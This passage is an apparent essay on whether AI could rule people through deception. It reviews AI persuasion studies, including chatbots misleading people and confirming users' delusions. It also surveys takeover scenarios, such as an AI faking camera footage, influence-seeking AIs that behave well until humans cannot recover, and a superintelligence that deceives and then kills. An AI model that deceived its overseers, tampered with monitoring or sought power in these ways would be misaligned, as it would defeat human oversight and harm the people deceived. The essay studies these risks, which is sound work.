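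When AIs have made more claims, they have also tended to make more false ones. Across the *Science* experiments, a fact-checking model that mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newest version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

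Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whom Nature Asia quotes on Lin's experiments, warn that an AI with uneven knowledge can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

The people being persuaded had little protection against false claims. In the contest with the debaters, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether people felt lied to. An AI that makes many claims because they persuade fits Klenk's account of manipulation, even if it isn't practising deception because nobody intends the false beliefs.

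### When the AI argues for the wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception with a quiz. People earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. For each question, a chat partner had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading the quiz taker. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

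| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55% |

Claude was better than paid humans at both helping people and misleading them. When Claude tried to mislead them, people did little better than a coin toss.

However, people became harder to fool as the quiz went on. On the first question they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but that gap shrank by about one point with each further question. Nearly all the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human partner made no real difference,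 perhaps because people expect less of a stranger than of a fluent machine. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model tested later, became less persuasive in a similar way. It had no significant lead over humans overall, though it misled people slightly more often than humans did.

A ruler's AI would probably lie less often than Claude did. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to catch it. The prosecutor in the formal model could avoid suspicion by keeping his reports of guilt close to the true rate. An AI that gave good advice on hundreds of ordinary matters could likewise mislead people on the few that affected its goals, because each honest answer would make them more likely to believe it later.

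### From opinions to actions

Ruling people means getting them to act, which opinion surveys don't measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 participants, all UK adults, talked to an AI for about seven minutes and could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. An AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a control group who had chatted about something neutral.

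The researchers found no correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how many signatures it produced, either across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation or across eight strategies in the later study. Giving facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Letting the AI mix all the strategies raised signatures most, by 23.7 points. With so few approaches to compare, the researchers could have missed a weak correlation.

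The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from those who already did. This resembles the formal model, in which the prosecutor has the most power over a judge who is already half inclined to convict. An AI may therefore be better at getting a ruler's supporters to act than at getting opponents to obey.

Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. In the contest with professional canvassers, people could also give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is still far less extreme than shooting someone, which Harari thinks people would do for an AI that told them the right story.

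### How long the effect lasts

AI does less well on duration, one of the five measures of potency. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift in their opinions remained. In Lin's election experiments, about a third of the shift remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, with participants from the contest with the debaters and canvassers. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

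A single chat of about 14 minutes still has some effect on what people believe half a year later, which is impressive, but most of that effect fades in that time. A ruler could not rely on such a belief unless the AI kept renewing it, and a chatbot that people consult every day would have the opportunity. These experiments don't show whether repeated conversations add up or whether people get tired of them, as Claude's quiz takers did.

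### Everyday conversations

Chatbots may use persuasive techniques even when nobody has told them to change people's minds. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on subjects such as mental health and politics, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI messages examined. Only 63% of human replies to the same questions on Reddit contained one. The AI's most common technique was appealing to logic, so the count largely reflects the fact that chatbots give reasons. A language model played the user, so the study can't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

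*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations and rate each for its *potential* to distort the user's view of reality. The rating depends only on what was said, so the potential is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information, even if the user doesn't believe it. The models rated the potential severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

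The researchers then looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy and then confronting the supposed conspirators. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. This search also covered conversations with only moderate potential, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076% with severe potential. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential and 48,000 with signs of actual distortion.

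Usually the user suggested the false belief, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some users became convinced that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them.

People seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users were less happy when they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. A company that trained its AI only to please users might therefore teach it to confirm their false beliefs. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's standard training signal, which also rewards honesty and harmlessness, on artificial examples, it did not clearly encourage or discourage this behavior.

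The method can't show how many people Claude has misled. It examines one conversation at a time, so it misses users who act on a false belief without coming back to say so. It also misses plausible errors that neither the user nor the rating model detects, so Sharma and colleagues think their figure for actual distortion is probably a minimum. But some of the users they counted may have arrived with the delusion and would have kept it without Claude. Finding out would require a comparison with similar people who had talked to a friend, or to nobody.

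For premise 3, the direction of the influence matters more than how often it occurs. Claude went along with what each user already suspected, which produced thousands of separate stories. A ruler needs an AI that gets many people to believe the same story, or at least one the ruler has chosen.

### The sponsored bookshelf

A chatbot used for selling does push people toward particular choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to keep from a real catalogue. They randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored" without telling the participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put these books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

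| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

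Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search page had almost no effect on that rate, while the chatbot that promoted the books tripled it. The labels made no significant difference, which fits Klenk's view, that manipulation can work in the open, better than the view that it depends on secrecy.

When the chatbot hid its intention, its effect above chance fell by half, but fewer people noticed any bias. Only 15% of that group did, compared with 22% of those whose chatbot promoted the books without hiding its intention. A ruler who wanted to avoid discovery would face the same trade-off between the strength of the influence and the risk of being noticed.

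Participants could exchange the book they had chosen for a dollar, and about a third kept it, whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored books.

This experiment is closer to Harari's "oracle" than the political ones, because people came to the chatbot with a need and got most of their information about the options from it. It also shows how favourable the conditions have to be. Few people care much which book they read next, and a wrong choice wastes an evening. Somebody deciding whether to join a strike would start with stronger views and would probably ask other people.

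### News, pictures and voices

An AI could mislead people about public affairs only if they learned about public affairs from it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, including about politics, but far fewer have regularly used them for news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey covering 48 markets, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. The figures have probably risen since then, but in that survey even young people relied on AI for news far less than they would on the oracle Harari describes.

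AI can also reach people who never use a chatbot, through images and recordings that others share. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, more than 12,500 people distinguished real images from AI-generated ones correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Voices are about as hard to judge. In a study published the same year, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. AI-generated images and cloned voices have both improved since, so people today may do worse.

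Convincing fakes weaken one of the main safeguards against partial control, people's ability to check what they hear against what they see. They also make it easier for a ruler who has been caught to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. But people usually also judge a picture by who sent it and whether anyone they trust has confirmed it, and better image generators do not change either of these.

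### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than fears of propaganda suggest. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that communication could not have evolved if listeners had believed whatever anyone told them, and that people therefore compare a message with what they already believe, judge the quality of the argument, and consider whether they can trust the speaker. He concludes that mass persuasion succeeds mostly when it tells people what they are already inclined to think, as Nazi radio did in cities with a history of anti-Semitism.

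Mercier also questions how much people act on the strange things they say they believe. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a ring of child abusers. Many Americans told pollsters that they believed something like this, but only one man turned up with a rifle to free the children. Others left bad reviews of the restaurant. A ruler gains little from beliefs that people state but don't act on, so this is a problem for premise 1 as well as premise 3.

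Mercier applied this view to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay. They argue that the internet already holds more false stories than people want to read, so producing more will change little. The spread of such stories is limited by demand, which comes mainly from a small group of people who seek them out. Most people have little interest in politics and get their news from a few familiar outlets. More realistic fakes would also have little effect, because crude ones already satisfy the people who want them.

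The persuasion experiments do not show whether an AI could hold people's attention outside a study, because the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, and doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled arguments about politics. Messages also tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. An advert that reaches a million people changes more minds than an AI that is twice as persuasive but talks to ten thousand.

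A chatbot that people already use for other things doesn't need to compete as much for attention. The readers in the bookshop wanted a recommendation, and the Claude users whose delusions deepened kept coming back. But people mostly ask chatbots about their own affairs. About 40% of the Claude conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample were about software development. To influence politics, an AI would have to wait until the subject came up or raise it unprompted, which might make people suspicious.

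The evidence on whether people resist persuasion is mixed. Mercier expects people to respond to good arguments and to stop trusting a source that misleads them, and both happened in the experiments. But in the contest with the debaters, 48% of people who had disagreed with a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. People's vigilance worked in the quiz, where many of them half knew the answer, but they failed to notice which claims were false when an AI made dozens of claims about policy that nobody could check in a quarter of an hour.

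Sceptics can still point out that sources compete. In these experiments the AI usually faced no opponent. Afterwards, participants went back to newspapers, colleagues and families who had heard nothing from it, which may be one reason the effects faded. In a real dispute each side would have an AI. The formal model implies that rivals who can freely add evidence may cancel out each other's advantage, and Orbán's defeat suggests that a competitor can succeed even when one side controls most of a country's media.

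Competition protects people less if the competing voices have the same owner. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign can use the best AI, the few companies that build these systems can decide which positions their models will argue for. Someone who asked three chatbots with the same owner might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. At present, an AI can shift many people's opinions slightly and temporarily. To determine what they believe, it would have to control most of the sources they check against one another.

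## Catastrophe scenarios in which people are deceived rather than defeated

If people had already put an AI in charge of the sources they check against one another, it would not have to seize them. Since 2019, several researchers have described how this, or something like it, could lead to catastrophe without people first losing a war. Their scenarios differ in who deceives whom, whether the deception is intentional, and when force is used.

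### The camera and the missing diamond

The simplest case comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI operates it.

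For each possible sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the camera will show and estimates how much a person would like that footage. It then carries out the sequence with the highest score. Suppose one sequence locks the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a picture of it. Both get the same score because the footage looks the same. The AI can find a plan that fakes the footage without wanting to fool anybody, if it searches through enough plans, many of them too complicated for a person to follow. Without intent this isn't strictly deception, but the owner still wrongly believes that the diamond is safe.

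The obvious remedy is to install more cameras, including some that watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

People would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is safe than rely on the footage. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must have worked out that something would happen to the camera, so in some sense it knows, but getting it to say so is difficult. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and reward correct answers. An AI that reports what it has worked out would get all of these right, but so would one that says whatever a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers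 differ only when the footage fools people, and then the second AI will say that the diamond is safe.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training method that gives feedback only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee that the AI is honest, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. If nobody measured the sunshine, its developers can't check what it says about the sun. The proof doesn't show that dishonest AIs are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the AI.

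### Christiano's two stories

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a similar problem on the scale of a whole society. Christiano argued that AI will help people most with goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to find out what will make someone vote for a candidate than to help them decide whether they should. A police force that has to reduce complaints can prevent crimes, or it can hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors who want to do good with their profits may end up with advisers who merely convince them that they are doing good.

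At first people notice these failures and choose better measures. But as the world becomes harder to understand, they have to leave that job to AI too, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". It can happen without anyone lying or planning it, but it involves some force, since he expected law enforcement to coerce citizens as well as mislead them.

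The essay's other ending, the "bang", involves intent. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence. They would behave well while doing so gained them influence, and stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, perhaps during a war or after a serious cyberattack. Christiano also thought people might lose control without violence. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that the automated forces ignored it.

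*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows one such catastrophe from beginning to end. AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. People can no longer judge a robot's design or an argument for an investment, so they go by results, some of which turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

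People respond sensibly by penalising any apparent success that later proves false, auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. This works for a long time, and people live in beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier by every measure they have.

By now, however, machines build the sensors, carry the data and enforce the rules. Warnings lose their meaning, because AI auditors trained to look for danger always report some but can never demonstrate it in terms that people understand. Inspectors take a factory apart and can't tell what its components are for. Finally, the machines hack or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and falsify the records to show good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

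The machines in this story deceive people to protect their own scores. They do not want to rule, and people matter to them only as a possible source of bad reports. The story therefore supports premise 3, that an AI could gain control of what reaches people, better than it supports the conclusion that an AI could govern them this way. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that machines can take control away from people without gaining it themselves. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires accurate information about the world. By that definition, the people in Christiano's story begin to lose control while they are still healthy, rich and safe.

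Christiano didn't think events would go exactly like this. He expected AI to be somewhat easier to align with human intentions than in the story, and society to handle it less competently. He thought a messier version was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere and people shout at one another about it. That could still end in collapse, but it would be a poor illusion because everybody would know something was wrong.

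Knowing the truth might not help people by then. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, that workforce could clearly stop them from taking it back.

### Persuasion tools in human hands

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worried more about what people would use AI to do to each other. He listed software that tests which messages work, feeds that decide what people see, chatbots, and AI coaches that advise a human persuader on what to say next. He also speculated about drugs that make people suggestible. Movements would use such tools to win over outsiders and keep their own members loyal. He expected fewer, stronger ideologies to survive because the biggest movements would have the most money and data.

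In this scenario the intent comes from people, but perhaps none of them knows that the beliefs are false. Believers would use the tools on themselves to strengthen a faith they already hold. Kokotajlo thought the resulting violence could include revolutions, terrorism and another world war. He also worried that a society that reasons badly would be slower to notice other dangers from AI.

He expected the tools to improve gradually and people's defences to improve with them. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment. Chatbots have since gained the millions of daily users he imagined. He also thought AI would learn which approach works on each kind of person, but experiments so far suggest that such tailoring adds little.

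Kokotajlo was thinking of whole populations. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could start with the heads of a few AI companies, who tend to be optimistic about AI and biased towards what they helped create. Sceptics object that most people won't sit through long arguments from a machine, but these people have good reason to listen. The idea resembles Harari's remark that an AI could rule a dictatorship by managing one person's view of the world. But company heads answer to boards, staff and governments, so an AI that had persuaded one of them to do something drastic would probably have to persuade others too.

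### A culture that nobody steers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no deceiver. It treats ideas, customs and values as competing to spread, and some spread even though they harm the people who hold them. Until now that harm has been limited, because ideas needed people to pass them on and communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to lose out to their neighbours. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even consume most of a culture, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whatever it does to people.

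Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, and companies now usually train their models not to behave this way. The case shows that machines can pass on a pattern nobody designed, but it doesn't show that such patterns could take over a culture.

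Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that relied on AI would need its citizens even less. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not, and surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

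People can gradually lose control to AI without a deliberate grab for power. Companies and states adopt AI to keep up with rivals, and individuals use it because they enjoy a companion that is always patient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

This scenario gives little support to the idea of rule by illusion. People might hold many false beliefs by the end, but they would be powerless because nobody needed their work, taxes or consent, rather than because they were deceived. Even if they understood this, they would remain powerless because the automated police would still be there.

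Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people watch what is happening to them, disagree about its meaning and organise. Their expectations alone can change events, as when depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and ruin it. Fear of what AI might do could therefore cause an upheaval before AI had the abilities people feared.

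Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions that might resist. That plausibly explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička is probably right that the process would be more turbulent than they suggest. If so, force would enter earlier, in fights over whether to adopt AI, while governments still needed human police.

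### Would force decide it in the end?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think deception would be only a stage. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill us all. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, describes the book's fictional AI, Sable, which wipes out humanity with a laboratory-made cancer.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that an AI with internet access could trick, pay or blackmail people, or just ask them for help. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had done nothing deliberate to recruit them. An AI could use such helpers, or take over robots by hacking them or fooling their operators. It might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.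 Deceiving people would give the AI the physical means to stop relying on them.

An AI that didn't need people would have little reason to keep them deceived. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down. In chess, for example, a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone.

In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of human ability could defeat humanity by force if they rivalled it in numbers and resources. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

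Deception might still settle the outcome even when the AI finishes by force. Sable's plan, or any like it, works only if people don't discover it while they can still cut the power. By the time the cancer kills them, they have in effect already lost. Christiano's machines likewise use force only after people can no longer see what is happening.

An AI would also need living, cooperative people for some time. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the diamond example, says that to do without them, AI systems would have to run the mines, factories, chip plants and power stations, and build the robots that work in them, so that they could keep going and growing even if a plague killed every human. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. To avoid this, an AI would have to keep people working, and deceiving them might well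 be the easiest way.

According to this reply, deception matters mostly as a way for the AI to get through a dangerous period. During that period, which could be short, the AI might rule by illusion. Afterwards it could rule by force or do without human subjects altogether. It would continue to rule by illusion only if it still depended on people or wanted them alive for some other reason.

### Could the illusion last?

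Three common doubts about rule by illusion are that it takes constant upkeep, that hunger, illness and accidents would break through it, and that rivals would expose it.

A government that lies about poison gas has a serious problem keeping up the lie, because it has to fake more evidence every day. Christiano's machines have an easier task. People have already paid for the cameras, audits and forecasts, and have asked machines to maintain them. Most of what the machines conceal is also far from ordinary life. Hardly anyone knows what a robot factory should look like, so a false report about one doesn't have to match much that people have seen. Even so, the machines end up destroying sensors and killing people to keep the records clean, so the illusion becomes easy to maintain only once force backs it.

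An AI could not hide hunger behind false reports of plenty for more than a few days. In Christiano's scenario it doesn't need to, because the prosperity is real. People are well fed and well housed, and the only false belief they need to hold is that the system will go on looking after them. Illness and accidents would do little to reveal the deception if the hospitals worked. In the worst version of Kulveit's scenario, people might go hungry. They would know it at once, but they might have no bargaining power left.

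People's responses to accidents could also make the illusion stronger. In the 2021 story, people recognise the danger after the Ponzi scheme and the faked revenue, and they penalise every kind of fraud they can detect. This teaches the machines to avoid anything that people will later recognise as fraud. In the 2019 essay, Christiano warned that if people become good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

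Rivals are the best protection of the three. In the formal model, a prosecutor and a defence attorney who can each add evidence reveal the truth, and a vault owner could likewise use a second AI to look for tampering. But the judge in the model understands all the evidence, while the people in Christiano's story cannot tell which AI is right when one says a factory is safe and another says it is dangerous. The AIs might also share an interest in hiding something, as the factory and its auditors did.

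A rival state would have strong reasons to find out whether its enemy's defences were real. But if it discovered that an AI was feeding false reports to the enemy's generals, it might keep quiet and exploit the deception. In the 2021 story, rivalry between the United States and China mainly keeps people from shutting their machines down. Each country still could, but neither will do so alone for fear of becoming militarily irrelevant. Rivalry therefore makes a worldwide illusion much harder to maintain while people can still judge evidence for themselves, but it also pushes them to hand that judgement over to AI sooner.

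### Manipulation in company policy and law

Companies and regulators have begun to treat manipulation as a possible cause of severe harm, though they disagree about how to classify it. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of capability that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. This fits Kokotajlo's scenario, in which people use the tools. The framework deals separately with models that might undermine human control on their own. Chin and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI measures its models' tendency to deceive and flatter because these traits might make a loss of control more likely.

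OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its list of tracked severe risks in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI said it would now handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework concentrates on capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion is unlikely to do that directly, but in most of the scenarios above it does harm indirectly, by keeping people from noticing or stopping something else.

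Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone intended harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves out some systems that a government might use to mislead its own people.

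In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help makers of the most capable general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, they must always assess four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and harmful manipulation. The last includes attempts to influence "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which covers both Kokotajlo's movements and the persuasion of a few company heads. OpenAI signed the code, agreeing to assess manipulation in Europe three months after dropping it from its own framework. Google also signed, but Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations on the makers of these models, whether or not they signed.

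These rules apply to one model or system at a time. They fit a chatbot that manipulates its users, and might cover an AI that tampers with a camera. They fit the slower scenarios of Christiano and Kulveit much less well, because the harm in those scenarios comes from thousands of systems that each do roughly what their owners asked.

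## Is a simulated world an illusion?

When the SmartVault's camera keeps showing a diamond that has been stolen, the owner falsely believes it is still there. The captives in *The Matrix* seem to be similarly mistaken about everything. Erion and Smith (2002), in *In Defense of Truth*, take the usual view that the machines fool them into thinking they are out reading books and watching football when they are lying in small containers. The philosopher David Chalmers argues instead, in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), that someone who has always lived in a simulation is right about nearly all everyday matters, including whether she has hands.

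If Chalmers is right, The Matrix, the best-known story of rule by illusion, involves much less illusion than it seems to, and the machines' power over their captives must come largely from something other than illusion.

### Three claims and a pair of hands

Chalmers starts from an old sceptical argument with two premises. The first is that nobody can be certain they are not in a simulation. The second is that someone in a simulation who thinks she is in Tucson, Arizona, is probably wrong. If both are true, nobody knows that they are in Tucson, and the same goes for almost everything else people believe about the world around them. Chalmers accepts the first premise, whatever the odds that we are simulated, but argues against the second.

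He considers a person whose mind has always received its perceptions from a computer simulation of a whole world and sent its decisions back to it. He argues that supposing we are in her position means supposing three things about our own world.

One hypothesis is that physics rests on computation. Beneath electrons and quarks there would be a level of bits, which change according to a program. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have both seriously proposed something like this. If they are right, electrons still exist, just as molecules exist even though they consist of atoms.

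Another claim is that beings outside our space and time made the world. Many religious people already believe this and still believe that they have hands.

The remaining claim is that our minds lie outside physical space but perceive it and act on it. Descartes believed roughly this. Few scientists now agree with him, but if he was right, people still have bodies and live in places such as Tucson.

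None of the three claims makes ordinary beliefs false, separately or together. If we add that the makers designed the computation to simulate a world, the claims describe the lifelong captive's situation, in which a mind outside the space it perceives interacts with a computation that somebody built. Chalmers concludes that discovering we were in a simulation would be like discovering quantum mechanics. We would learn something strange about what chairs are made of, but the chairs would still exist.

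One objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A computer can simulate a storm without anyone getting wet. Chalmers replies that a program detailed enough to track every particle has enough structure that it could turn out to underlie real particles. If it does, it doesn't matter what kind of machine runs it or why anyone built it. He adds that the program must also cause people's experiences in the right way. A weather computer with nobody connected to it contains only a simulation of a storm, whereas the captive's simulation has caused every experience of rain they have had since childhood.

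By the same reasoning, even Descartes's demon deceives his victim less than Descartes thought. The demon has to keep track of a world to decide what she should see next. If he keeps track of all of it in his head, Chalmers says, her table exists and consists of the demon's thoughts. Chalmers finds only one clear case in which she would be wrong about the whole external world, where her experiences have no cause and look orderly by a gigantic coincidence.

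### What Neo means by "hair"

Chalmers thinks Neo is right when he believes he has hair, even though his body in the pod is bald. Neo learned the word "hair" from the heads he saw in the Matrix, so he uses it to refer to simulated hair, which he has. For the same reason, Chalmers thinks the boy in the film who tells Neo "There is no spoon" is mistaken. The boy uses "spoon" to refer to simulated spoons, and there is one in front of him.

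Someone whose brain is in a dark laboratory can still be right that she is walking in the sun, because what matters is the world her mind perceives and acts on, wherever the mind itself is. Chalmers illustrates this by supposing again that Descartes was right about souls. An angel who inspected a walker's soul would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be wrong to infer that the walker was indoors.

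The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the idea that words refer to what their speakers have been in contact with. In 1975 he imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ, even if they know no chemistry and nothing in their heads distinguishes them from us. In 1981 he applied this to a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer. Its words "brain" and "vat" refer to things in its simulated world. It is not a simulated brain in a simulated vat, so its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false. The same thought is also false for anyone who is not in a vat, so Putnam concluded that we are not brains in vats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* calls this an "apparent refutation" of one version of the hypothesis.

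Putnam wanted to show that the hypothesis is false, whereas Chalmers thinks it could be true and would leave our beliefs largely intact. Chalmers also thinks Putnam ruled out only one way of stating it. People can be sure they don't live in *the* Matrix, because that name refers to a machine in a film. But "simulation" is a general term, so the same argument can't show that they aren't in a simulation of some kind.

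Putnam and Chalmers also argue in opposite orders. Putnam started from the theory that thoughts refer to whatever they have the right causal connection to, and suggested from this that a brain in a vat may have true beliefs. Chalmers finds this inconclusive, because the theory leaves open which connections are the right ones. Chemists once explained fire by "phlogiston", a substance they thought burning things released. The word referred to nothing, even though they had plenty of contact with fires, and a captive's word "hand" might also refer to nothing. Chalmers therefore argues first that the simulated world would be real, and then concludes that the captive's words refer to things in it.

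He also thinks some words can't change their reference in this way. "Friend" and "action" mean the same inside a simulation as outside, because they describe minds and what minds do. A captive has friends only if the others have minds. Chalmers doesn't discuss the phrase "in charge", but it seems to work like "friend" rather than "hair". If someone believes that nobody outside her world controls it, growing up there can't by itself make her belief true.

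### Two objections

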